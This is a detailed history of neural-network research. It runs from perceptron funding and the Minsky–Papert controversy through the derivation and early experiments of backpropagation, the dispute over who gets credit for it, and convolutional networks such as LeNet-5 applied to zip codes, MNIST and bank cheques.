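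Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, whereas ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or millions. He was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the 1969 book. O'Brien remembered larger sums, of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed their loss on the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence-funded research to have direct military relevance. But the amendment applied to the 1970 budget, so it can explain only the last of Rosenblatt's funding troubles. Denicoff and his predecessor Marshall Yovits both doubted that more money would have rescued the perceptron. They were hardly neutral, since they had helped decide its funding, but no one could point to a promising training method that lacked only money.

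The builders most consistently blamed the lack of a training method. Rosen called it "most critical", and Widrow and Nilsson described the same obstacle. They were speaking after backpropagation had become famous as the missing method, which might have led them to remember the problem as more important than it was. But Hawkins, Rosenblatt and Nilsson had all described it in print between 1961 and 1965.

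Widrow's case also helps to separate the training problem from funding as explanations. He moved to a field where one trained layer was enough, rather than following ARPA's money into symbolic AI. The motives at SRI were more mixed. Rosen said that research money was running out and that it was "getting harder to do a little more each time". Persuading ARPA to pay for Shakey then took him up to two years, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. The training problem therefore best explains why the groups stopped, while funding best explains SRI's new direction and why so few others took the groups' place.

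### Olazaran's account of how the dispute ended

Olazaran argues that the 1969 book was the "last push" in a dispute that was already nearly over. He draws on a school of sociology that holds that evidence alone never settles a scientific controversy, because the losing side can always interpret it differently. In this view, a controversy ends when one side has gathered so many resources, such as funding, machines and institutional support, that the other can no longer make itself heard.

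In his 1970 review of *Perceptrons*, Block accepted Minsky and Papert's theorems but disagreed with them about what a perceptron was for. Minsky and Papert treated parity and connectedness as serious failures, since an ordinary computer program handles both easily. Block replied that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, or easily tell which of the two patterns on the book's cover is all in one piece. He argued that a perceptron, if it was a model of human perception, should have difficulty with these tasks too.

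By the time Block wrote this, hardly anyone was left to take up his argument, and many people came to believe that the theorems discredited all neural networks. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, calls this interpretation the "official" history. Olazaran argues that it resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, which gained legitimacy from the belief that neural networks had failed. In 1976, for instance, the symbolic AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing theories as evidence for their own.

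Olazaran's account explains well how a result about one kind of network came to be seen as a judgment on the whole field. It is less convincing on why the field was already so weak. His method does not allow him to treat one side's technical superiority as a cause of its victory, because he thinks the controversy itself decides what counts as superior. Yet his interviews describe three groups, with different machines and sponsors, that all ran into the same problem. More allies would have given them more time to look for a solution, but would not have removed the problem itself, which was that the slope of a threshold unit is zero.

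### Research in the 1970s

Minsky claimed in 1981 that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject. This may be fair for perceptrons themselves, but work on other neural networks continued, especially in Europe and Japan. Much of it moved closer to brain science and psychology. Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how nerve connections could arrange themselves into maps, in which neighbouring cells in one sheet connect to neighbouring cells in another. James Anderson in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland studied associative memories, which recall a whole stored pattern from a part of it. Stephen Grossberg developed networks that learned without being given correct answers. Jack Cowan and Arbib in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan also continued their work.

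In Britain, James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for the Science Research Council treated computer models of the nervous system as one of the field's three main areas. American AI laboratories gave such work much less attention. According to the psychologist David Rumelhart, the people doing it were "pretty much in isolation" and not very visible to other fields. In 1979 Anderson and Geoffrey Hinton, a young British researcher, held a small meeting in La Jolla, California, to bring some of them together. Anderson told Olazaran that many of them had been doing the same thing without knowing it.

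## Training hidden layers with backpropagation

The 1979 meeting in La Jolla got David Rumelhart interested in neural networks, and he decided to spend at least five years finding out what they could do. He had read *Perceptrons* and thought the missing piece was a way to train more than one layer. According to Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation*, a history based mainly on interviews with the people involved, he had found one by 1982. The method, backpropagation, computes how the output error depends on every weight in a network, including those of hidden units. Gradient descent can then adjust all of them.

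### A smooth curve in place of the threshold

Rumelhart started from the Widrow–Hoff rule, which trains a unit as if its output were simply its weighted sum. Several layers of such units can do no more than one, so he gave each unit an output that follows a smooth S-shaped curve. The usual choice was the logistic function, in which the total is the weighted sum plus the bias, and e is about 2.718:

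output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of 0 gives an output of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Further out, the curve flattens towards 1 or 0, so a unit with large weights behaves almost like a threshold unit. But the output never jumps, so gradient descent can use its slope, which has a simple formula:

slope = output × (1 − output)

The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 when a unit's output is 0.5 and about 0.1 when the output is 0.88, so units in the middle of their range change faster than those that are nearly on or nearly off. The output could reach exactly 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues usually trained their networks towards targets of 0.1 and 0.9.

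### Deriving the error signals

The derivation of backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus. A weight affects a unit's total input, which affects the unit's output, which affects the error. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is the product of the slopes of these three steps.

It helps to give each unit an error signal, which is the rate at which the network's error falls as that unit's total rises. Raising a weight slightly raises the total by the same amount times the input on that connection. The rule for every weight in the network is therefore:

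change in weight = learning rate × error signal × input

For an output unit, the error is half the squared difference between the desired and actual output. As the output rises, this error falls at a rate of (desired − output). As the total rises, the output rises at a rate of output × (1 − output). Multiplying the two gives:

error signal of an output unit = (desired − output) × output × (1 − output)

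A hidden unit has no desired output, but it affects the error only through the units it feeds. Raising its output by a small amount raises the total of each later unit by that amount times the connecting weight, and the later unit's error signal gives the resulting fall in the error. Adding up all the routes and multiplying by the hidden unit's own slope gives:

error signal of a hidden unit = output × (1 − output) × sum of (weight to each later unit × that unit's error signal)

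This formula uses error signals only from later units, so the calculation can start at the output and work backwards one layer at a time, through any number of layers. At each layer it multiplies the error signal by another slope of at most 0.25, which later caused trouble in networks with many layers.

### One forward and one backward pass

Suppose a network is learning exclusive-or, which a single unit cannot compute. It has two inputs, one hidden unit and one output unit, and the inputs feed both units. The hidden unit has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −2. The output unit has weights of 1 and 1 from the inputs, −2 from the hidden unit, and a bias of −1. Both inputs are on, so the desired output is 0.

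| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's total | 1 + 1 − 2 | 0 |
| Hidden unit's output | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| Output unit's total | 1 + 1 − (2 × 0.5) − 1 | 0 |
| Output unit's output | 1 / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
| Error | ½ × (0 − 0.5)² | 0.125 |
| Output unit's error signal | (0 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Hidden unit's error signal | 0.5 × 0.5 × (−2) × (−0.125) | 0.0625 |

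The output is too high, so the output unit's error signal is negative. The hidden unit connects to the output through a negative weight, so increasing its activation would lower the output, and its error signal is therefore positive. Backpropagation computes this signal without anyone specifying what the hidden unit should do.

With a learning rate of 1, the output unit's bias and its two weights from the inputs each fall by 0.125. Its weight from the hidden unit falls by only 0.0625, because the hidden unit's output was 0.5. The hidden unit's weights and bias each rise by 0.0625. A second forward pass with the new weights gives an output of 0.38 and an error of 0.071.

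One could also find the slopes by changing each weight slightly and measuring the error again. Raising one of the hidden unit's original weights from 1 to 1.01 lowers the error by about 0.000624, which is close to 0.01 times the hidden error signal of 0.0625. But this method takes an extra forward pass for every weight, or 10,000 extra passes for each step in a network with 10,000 weights. Backpropagation needs only one backward pass, which takes about as much work as a forward pass. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) quotes a 1982 remark by the mathematician Phil Wolfe that many people wrongly expected the work to grow with the number of variables. Backpropagation does use more memory, because the backward pass needs the values from the forward pass.

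### Hinton's doubts

When Rumelhart told Geoffrey Hinton about backpropagation in 1982, Hinton explained why he thought it wouldn't work. His first objection, which came from Rosenblatt's book, was that if all the weights start out equal, hidden units in the same layer receive identical error signals and change in the same way, so they can never take on different roles. Small random starting weights avoid this problem.

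Hinton's other objection was that gradient descent would get stuck in local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the weights where any small change increases the error, even though a better setting exists elsewhere. A single unit trained by the Widrow–Hoff rule has an error landscape shaped like a bowl, with only one lowest point. With hidden units, the landscape can have many valleys, and no theorem guaranteed that training would end in a good one.

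Hinton went back to the Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off with probabilities that depend on the weights. Its learning rule was elegant but very slow. Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on it with him, tried backpropagation and found it about ten times faster. After more than a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines, Hinton asked his research group for a volunteer to program backpropagation. Nobody wanted to, partly because real neurons were thought to send only on-off signals, so he wrote the program himself in a weekend.

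Hinton's first test nearly put him off the method again. The network had eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, and had to switch on the output that matched the active input. Three on-off units have eight possible combinations, so he expected the hidden layer to use a binary code. When he didn't find one, he decided that the method was "not that good after all". Then he looked at the error, which was zero. In the solution that Rumelhart and colleagues published, some hidden units had settled at 0.5, a value that a Boltzmann machine's on-off units could not take.

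### Exclusive-or and local minima

The 1985 report tested the method on problems that need hidden units. One network, with a single hidden unit and direct connections from input to output, learned exclusive-or after 558 sweeps through the four patterns. Its hidden unit had a bias of 2.2 and a weight of −6.4 from each input. The output unit had a bias of 6.3, a weight of −4.2 from each input and a weight of −9.4 from the hidden unit.

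| Inputs on | Hidden unit's total | Hidden unit's output | Output unit's total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.90 | −2.16 | 0.10 |
| One | −4.2 | 0.01 | 1.96 | 0.88 |
| Both | −10.6 | 0.00 | −2.10 | 0.11 |

The hidden unit detects when neither input is on and switches the output off. When both inputs are on, they switch the output off together. A person would probably have made the hidden unit detect when both inputs are on instead.

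Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and the networks got stuck only twice. Both failures happened in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. The network answered two patterns correctly and gave 0.5 for the other two, and after 6,587 presentations of each pattern, further training only made the weights larger. With a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the network escaped.

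Yves Chauvin, a student in the group, found that more hidden units made learning faster. The network needed about 245 presentations on average with two hidden units and about 120 with 32. The learning rate mattered more. With eight hidden units, raising it from 0.1 to 0.75 cut the average from about 450 presentations to 68, but higher rates made learning unstable. The researchers also sped up training by adding to each step a large fraction, usually 0.9, of the previous step. This technique, called momentum, reduces zigzagging across narrow valleys in the error surface and builds up speed along their floors.

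Local minima were common on one task, the addition of two two-digit binary numbers. With two hidden units, the smallest number that can solve it, the network failed about half the time. One hidden unit has to detect the first carry and pass it to the other, but the connection between them ran in only one direction. If the wrong unit learned to detect the first carry, it could not pass it to the other, and the network output 4 for 3 + 3. Adding a third hidden unit prevented this failure every time.

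In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues concluded from small experiments, without proof, that poor local minima were a problem only in networks with barely enough connections for their task. Each added connection gives the error surface another dimension, which may provide a way around barriers that existed with fewer connections.

### What the hidden units learned to represent

Parity, which Minsky and Papert had used to show the limits of perceptrons, took longer to learn. A network with four inputs and four hidden units solved it after 2,825 presentations of each of the 16 patterns. Its hidden units had learned to count the inputs that were off, whereas those in the hand-designed parity network based on Minsky and Papert's 1967 formula counted the inputs that were on. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that they had not thought of this solution before the network learned it.

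Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams were also surprised that two hidden units were always enough to detect whether a row of inputs is symmetrical about its centre. For six inputs, one hidden unit learned weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. A symmetrical pattern gives a sum of zero because mirror-image inputs have opposite weights. The sizes of the weights on each side are roughly in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side adds up to a different number, which only its mirror image can cancel. The other hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed. Any asymmetry therefore switches on one of the two units, which turns the output off. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

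Another network had to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and at any of four rotations. Each hidden unit received input from a three-by-three patch of squares, and the researchers forced all the hidden units to use the same weights. Whatever the network learned in one place then applied everywhere, so unlike Rosenblatt's perceptron, it did not need training in every position. In several runs, the hidden units stayed on unless the letter touched their patch. A T is less compact than a C, so it switched off 21 units instead of 20, and the output unit used this difference to tell the letters apart.

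In most of these experiments, the training set included every pattern the network could receive, so the results show that backpropagation can find a solution but not that the solution works on new examples. The family-tree network is better evidence of generalization because it correctly answered four questions left out of its training. It was trained on the relationships among 24 people in two families, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same structure. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality, age or kinship.

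These 24 units fed a layer of only six hidden units. After 1,500 sweeps, one hidden unit mainly distinguished English people from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same place on the other tree produced similar activity. What the network learned about one family therefore helped it with the other. Rosenblatt's association units could not have developed such features because their incoming connections were random and fixed.

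Many networks were harder to interpret. When a network had more hidden units than it needed, it usually represented information as a pattern of activity across them, and no single unit had a clear meaning.

### Earlier inventors

Several people had worked out the same calculation before Rumelhart. In the early 1960s, engineers were working backwards through a sequence of steps to find how a change at each one would affect the final result, for example when choosing the best controls for a vehicle along its path. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) lists Henry Kelley (1960), Arthur Bryson (1961) and Stuart Dreyfus (1962) among those who discussed gradient descent in systems with many stages. It also lists a 1967 paper by Shun-ichi Amari. Rumelhart later accepted that Amari had probably discovered the method too, but said that Amari "didn't do anything with it".

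Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, wanted to know how much each rounding error in a long computer calculation changes the final answer. His 1970 master's thesis describes how to find all these effects in one backward pass through the calculation. The method is now called "reverse mode of automatic differentiation", and *Automatic Differentiation* (2015) treats backpropagation as essentially the same procedure applied to a neural network and its error. But Linnainmaa did not promote it as an efficient way to compute slopes, and it was 1976 before he published part of the thesis in English.

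In about 1971, Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed training neural networks with several layers by making the units' outputs differentiable. By his own later account, his committee first doubted that this would work and then rejected a simplified version as too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He also asked Minsky for support, arguing that neurons send volleys of spikes whose strength varies smoothly. Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and refused to get involved.

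Werbos finally got his doctorate in 1974 with a thesis that used the method to fit a statistical model forecasting nationalism and political assimilation. Its title, *Beyond Regression*, did not mention neural networks. Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher, borrowed a copy in 1975, lost it under other papers, and later wondered whether he would have read it with a different title. Werbos did not publish a fuller account until 1982.

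Minsky's reply may help explain why the groups of the 1960s missed the method. They knew gradient descent, and Widrow had applied it to a single unit, but they mostly modelled neurons as on-off switches. Widrow later said no one at the time knew anything about smooth units, although Rosenblatt's 1962 book covered perceptrons with continuous outputs. Liu still finds it puzzling that none of these researchers developed backpropagation, and thinks bad luck is the most likely explanation.

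By the mid-1980s, more people were looking for a way to train hidden layers. David Parker derived a similar rule, which he called "learning-logic", and Yann LeCun published a related one in France in 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues credited Parker and LeCun in 1985 and 1986. Their 1986 paper in *Nature* did not cite Linnainmaa, Werbos or Amari.

### The dispute over credit

Hinton has said that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation are "completely wrong" (Synced, 2020). The argument over credit resumed in October 2024, when he and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible.

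Grossberg, whose work on neural networks began in 1957, objected that Amari, Werbos and Parker had all developed backpropagation before Hinton. Yet Werbos recalls that when he asked Grossberg for support in the 1970s, Grossberg replied that the work had either been done before or was wrong. Schmidhuber went further in a comment below Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), a notice of a debate, calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" and accusing the winners of republishing methods by Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko without credit.

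Neither objection fits the official reasons for the prize well, at least for backpropagation. Demming (2024), in *The machine learning victories at the 2024 Nobel Prize Awards*, reports that Hinton won for Boltzmann machines. In its *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024), the Nobel Committee for Physics does count backpropagation among the advances of the 1980s, but it says that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams "reinvented" the method, and cites Linnainmaa and Werbos. The committee considers the three researchers' demonstration more important, because they trained networks to do things that are impossible without a hidden layer and explained what the hidden units did.

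This division of the credit is fair. Linnainmaa had the calculation and Werbos had the idea of using it on neural networks, but neither had persuaded other researchers that hidden layers could learn useful features. The complaint about citations is stronger. Rumelhart said that he had not known of the earlier work and admitted that "maybe we should have done better scholarship". Not knowing could excuse the omission in the 1986 paper, but not a failure to credit the earlier inventors once their work was widely known.

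### Minsky and Papert's objection in 1988

In an epilogue to the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert argued that backpropagation was only a particular way to compute a gradient. They said many of its supporters had mistaken it for a new kind of learning that escaped the known limits of hill-climbing, the general method of improving a solution by small steps. Gradient descent is hill-climbing that lowers an error instead of raising a score. AI programs that used hill-climbing had often done well on small problems but got stuck or became hopelessly slow on larger ones. Minsky and Papert also suspected that smooth units were an inefficient trick for tasks that really consist of yes-or-no decisions.

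Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that backpropagation was "not a good discovery" because it typically took 100,000 repetitions and could not learn anything difficult.

The published experiments gave some support to this worry. Four-input parity has only 16 patterns, but learning it took more than 45,000 presentations in all, and each extra input doubles the number of patterns. In the symmetry network, the largest weight doubles with each extra pair of inputs, so a 40-input version would need one weight about 500,000 times as large as another. But these tasks are unusually hard in this respect, because changing a single input can reverse the right answer. In many practical tasks, such as recognising a letter, small changes to the input usually don't change the answer.

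Researchers who modelled thought with such networks called themselves connectionists, and they replied mainly with results. Rumelhart and colleagues had conceded in 1985 that they had no definitive answers about local minima or learning time, but their simulations made them optimistic about both. By 1988 connectionists could also point to Sejnowski's NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English. Critics had warned Sejnowski that a network with 18,629 weights would memorise its training examples and fail on new words, but with enough examples it pronounced new words well.

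NETtalk was good evidence that backpropagation could work on more than tiny logic problems, but it did not show how training time would grow on larger problems. Minsky complained that there was no theory of which problems such methods could handle, and the connectionists had none to offer.

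## Reading handwritten digits with convolutional networks

Exclusive-or and parity are artificial problems, so solving them did not show whether backpropagation could perform a practical task. The US Postal Service wanted machines to read zip codes, the five-digit codes that direct American mail. In 1989, Yann LeCun and others at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey trained a network to recognise single digits from real envelopes. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image.

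### Local connections, shared weights and subsampling

In a fully connected layer, every unit receives every pixel. The layer has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of all the images in the same way. It also has to learn a feature separately at each place it can appear, which takes many training examples.

A convolutional layer has local connections, so each unit receives only a small patch of the image, which is enough to contain an edge, a corner or the end of a stroke. The units form groups called feature maps. All units in a map share the same weights, so they detect the same feature in different places, as the hidden units did in the network that distinguished a T from a C.

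A subsampling layer then shrinks each map, usually by averaging two-by-two blocks of units. The exact position of a feature matters little once the network has found it. A 7 has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down, but their exact positions vary between writers.

Suppose an image has 5 by 5 pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for paper, and shows a vertical stroke three pixels high in the second column. Each unit receives a patch of 2 by 2 pixels. Its weights are −1 for the two left pixels and +1 for the two right pixels, and its bias is zero. To keep the numbers simple, each unit outputs its weighted sum if this is positive and 0 otherwise.

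The patch in the top left corner has paper on the left and ink on the right, so the total is −0 + 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. One pixel further along, the ink is on the left, the total is −2 and the output is 0. There are 16 positions for the patch, which give a map of 4 by 4:

| Row | Image | Feature map | Feature map if the stroke moves one column right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
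| 2 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 0 0 | | |

The units respond to the left edge of the stroke, and when the stroke moves, the response moves with it. Averaging each two-by-two block of the map gives 1 and 0 for the top half and 0.25 and 0 for the bottom half, and the moved stroke gives the same four numbers. Moving the stroke one more column would push the response into the next block and change the averages, so one subsampling layer makes a network tolerant of only small shifts.

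This feature map has 16 units but only four weights and a bias to learn. If each unit had its own bias and its own weight for every pixel, there would be 16 × 26 = 416 numbers to learn. The saving grows with the size of the image. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network that takes in an image of 32 by 32 pixels and has 4,704 units in the six maps of its first layer. Connecting every unit to every pixel would require about 4.8 million weights and biases. Restricting each unit to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels reduces this to 122,304, and sharing the weights and bias within each map reduces it to 156.

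Backpropagation needs one small change to train shared weights. It still finds the slope for each connection as if that connection had its own weight, but then adds up the slopes of all the connections that share a weight.

Having fewer weights reduces overfitting. LeCun and colleagues cite work showing that the gap between test error and training error is roughly proportional to (h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h measures the range of functions the network can fit, and α is between 0.5 and 1. Halving h therefore narrows the gap as much as doubling the number of examples. But if h is too small, the network cannot fit the training examples, so the designer has to remove only weights that the task does not need.

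### Fukushima's neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, had used this layout about ten years earlier. His 1975 network, the cognitron, treated a familiar pattern in a new position as a different pattern, much as Rosenblatt's perceptron did. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) solved this problem with a structure based on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's model of the visual system, in which "simple cells" respond to a feature in one place and "complex cells" respond to it anywhere within a small area.

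The neocognitron has alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features and are arranged in planes. All the cells in a plane have the same input weights, applied at different positions. Each C-cell receives signals from a group of neighbouring S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if at least one of them does. If the pattern shifts slightly, a neighbouring S-cell responds instead, and the C-cell still responds. Cells in later layers cover larger areas, and in the last layer each plane has a single C-cell that covers the whole image.

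The network learned without labels. Each time Fukushima presented a pattern, the program selected the S-cells with the largest outputs, at most one from each plane, and strengthened their connections from active inputs. It then made the same changes to every other cell in the plane. After many repetitions, each pattern in the simulation switched on its own C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared.

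This procedure learns features that recur in the images, whether or not they help to tell a 4 from a 9. The Bell Laboratories group kept the alternating layers but trained them with backpropagation, which tends to learn features that do help, because the labels determine the error signal of every hidden unit.

### The 1989 network

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a single network that learns the entire mapping from a digit's image to its class. In an earlier zip-code network, researchers had chosen the weights of the first few layers by hand.

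The digits came from mail that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Contractors for the Postal Service had already done the hard task of locating the zip codes and separating their digits. The group scaled each digit to 16 by 16 pixels and used 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing.

Karpathy (2022), who re-created the experiment 33 years later, reports that the original network had about 1,000 units and 9,760 weights and took three days to train on a Sun workstation. The trained network misread ten of the training digits (0.14%) and 102 of the test digits (5.0%). The wide gap between these error rates shows that it had overfitted despite its shared weights. Karpathy believes this was the first real-world use of a network trained end to end with backpropagation.

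Minsky had complained that backpropagation typically took 100,000 repetitions. Training this network took 167,693 presentations, so his estimate was about right, but he was wrong that the method could learn nothing difficult. The network saw each image only 23 times, far less often than the patterns in the parity experiment were repeated. Handwritten examples of the same digit have much in common, so a change of weights that helps with one 3 usually helps with many others.

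### The 1% error rate

The lower error rate of 1% often cited for this work comes from a smaller network and a different way of counting. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues cut a design to 2,578 weights, about a quarter of the original number, by removing the less useful ones. They also added printed digits to the training and test sets. The network misread 3.4% of the whole test set, but all the errors were on handwritten digits, so its error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%.

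To reach an error rate of 1%, the system had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits as too doubtful to read. It accepted a digit only if the strongest output was high enough, the second strongest was low enough, and the difference between them was large enough. Rejecting doubtful digits makes sense for a post office, because a clerk can read a rejected envelope, while a misread zip code sends the letter to the wrong place.

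Le Cun and colleagues set these three thresholds using the test set, so the 9% rejection rate is somewhat optimistic, although tuning only three numbers leaves little room for overfitting. The rate is also for single digits. If rejections were independent, only about 62% of five-digit zip codes (0.91⁵) would have every digit accepted. The real share was probably higher, since a careless writer tends to write several digits of the same code badly.

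Many of the errors had little to do with the network. About half came from digits that had been cut out badly, and another quarter from digits with the wrong label. The remaining errors were roughly two dozen misread digits out of 2,007, some of which were ambiguous even to people.

### LeNet-5 and the MNIST digits

By 1998, faster computers and more data had made larger networks practical. LeNet-5 had 60,000 weights:

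| Layer | Units | Weights, including biases |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 6 maps of 28 × 28 | 156 |
| Subsampling | 6 maps of 14 × 14 | 12 |
| Convolution | 16 maps of 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| Subsampling | 16 maps of 5 × 5 | 32 |
| Fully connected | 120 | 48,120 |
| Fully connected | 84 | 10,164 |

Only the first four layers scan the image, and they contain less than 3% of the network's weights. Units in the second convolutional layer combine features from several earlier maps. The designers connected each map in this layer to a different selection of earlier maps so that each would learn different features.

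The last 84 units form a picture of 7 by 12 dots. The designers drew a stylised 7-by-12 version of every character, and training pushed the 84 outputs towards the drawing of the correct one. The network's answer is the character whose drawing is closest to the outputs. A zero and a capital O have similar drawings, so when the network confuses them, both get good scores and a later program can use the context to choose.

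To test LeNet-5, the group built a collection of digits called MNIST from two sets published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST had intended one set, written by Census Bureau employees, for training and the other, written by high-school students, for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read, so a poor test result could have come from the change of writers alone.

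LeCun and colleagues mixed the two sets. They put the digits of 250 students into the training set and those of 250 other students into the test set, then filled the rest of both with digits from the Census employees. This gave them 60,000 training digits and a test set from which they used 10,000, half from each source. They scaled every digit to fit into 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a 28 by 28 pixel field.

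LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits. Its error had fallen as the training set grew from 15,000 to 60,000 digits, so the group made 540,000 more by randomly shifting, stretching, squeezing and slanting the originals. Adding these to the training set reduced the error to 0.8%, or 82 test digits. Several of the 82 were easy for people to read but were written in styles that were rare in the training set.

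Better networks account for only part of the fall in error rate from 5.0% in 1989 to 0.8% in 1998. LeNet-1, a design from the zip-code work with only about 2,600 weights, misclassified just 1.7% of the MNIST digits, so much of the improvement must have come from the larger training set and from test digits that were easier to read.

### Support vector machines and other rivals

LeCun and colleagues compared their networks with many other methods on the same digits:

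| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| One layer of weighted sums | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 5.0% |
| Fully connected network, 300 hidden units | 4.7% |
| Fully connected network, hidden layers of 300 and 100 units | 3.05% |
| LeNet-1 | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Nearest neighbours with tangent distance | 1.1% |
| Reduced-set support vector machine | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5, with distorted training digits | 0.8% |
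| Best virtual support vector machine | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted training digits | 0.7% |

The nearest-neighbours method stores all the training images and gives a new digit the label of the ones most like it. Tangent distance compares images while ignoring small shifts, rotations and changes in line thickness. The networks in the last row had about 17,000 weights each, compared with LeNet-5's 60,000, and the second and third trained on a larger share of difficult digits. The error rates are uncertain by about 0.1 percentage points, so the last three rows are too close to rank.

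The support vector machine was the most serious rival. Like a perceptron, it separates two classes with a weighted sum and a threshold, but it chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The sum can include products of several pixels in place of single pixels. If each pixel is either 0 or 1, a product is 1 only when all of its pixels are 1, so these products are the same as Minsky and Papert's masks.

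An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion products of four pixels, far too many to compute one by one. The support vector machine avoids this by comparing the new image with selected training images, called support vectors. For each support vector, it multiplies matching pixels, adds the results, and raises the sum to the fourth power. A weighted sum of these numbers equals a weighted sum over all the products.

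Finding the support vectors is a minimisation problem without poor local minima, which appealed to researchers who distrusted backpropagation. The standard support vector machine also had no built-in information about the structure of images. LeCun and colleagues called its accuracy "most remarkable" because it would have done just as well with the pixels shuffled the same way in every image.

This accuracy took a lot of computation. The standard support vector machine needed about 14 million multiplications and additions to read one digit, and the virtual version, which trains on shifted copies of its support vectors, needed about twice as many. LeNet-5 needed roughly 400,000. The reduced-set version needed 650,000, and its error rate was only slightly higher.

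MNIST probably made rival methods look better than they would have been in use. Its digits were already separate, centred and of similar size, so tolerance of shifts gave little advantage. When the group also straightened slanted digits in advance, the error of the fully connected network with 300 hidden units fell from 4.7% to 1.6%, about the same as LeNet-1's. On a real document, stray marks and badly cut characters make such preparation unreliable. The group estimated that LeNet-5 could still read characters up to twice the usual size, shifted by half their height or rotated by 30 degrees.

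### Reading bank cheques

Banks paid people to type in the amounts on cheques, and they considered a machine worth buying if it could read half of the cheques with an error rate below 1%. LeNet-5 became part of a system that read these amounts. The hardest step is often finding where one character ends and the next begins. If a 4 is split down the middle, for example, its right half looks like a 1.

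The system therefore first picked out places on the cheque that might contain the amount, and cut each one up in many different ways. LeNet-5 then gave every piece a penalty for each of 95 characters and for a "rubbish" class of badly cut pieces. Another step ruled out strings that could not be an amount of money, and the system chose the remaining string with the lowest total penalty. If its confidence in this answer was too low, it passed the cheque to a person.

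In a test on 646 business cheques, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor also misread 1% but rejected 31%. These cheques were machine-printed, so the test did not measure how well the system read handwriting, although banks also used it for personal cheques.

The manufacturer NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and several American banks had been using it since June 1996. LeCun and colleagues report that it read several million cheques per day in their abstract and results, but millions per month in their introduction. Even the lower figure makes this a large commercial use of a neural network.

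### Why neural networks did not take over computer vision

Despite this success, the computer-vision community was largely ignoring neural networks by the late 1990s, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recalled in *Deep learning*.

The comparison on MNIST gave outsiders little reason to switch to convolutional networks, because several methods made about one error in a hundred and support vector machines were easier to train. LeNet-5 also depended on design choices that other people could not easily copy, such as which maps to connect, how large the starting weights should be and when to lower the learning rate. Karpathy had to guess part of the wiring of the 1989 network, because the original paper says only that it followed "a scheme that will not be discussed here".

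Convolutional networks were mainly valued for their speed and low memory use, which mattered more to a bank reading millions of cheques than to a researcher seeking the best score on a small set of pictures. LeCun and colleagues expected these advantages to grow as training sets became larger. Researchers had 60,000 labelled examples of digits. Photographs of everyday objects vary far more, and nobody had a labelled collection large enough to train a network on them from scratch.

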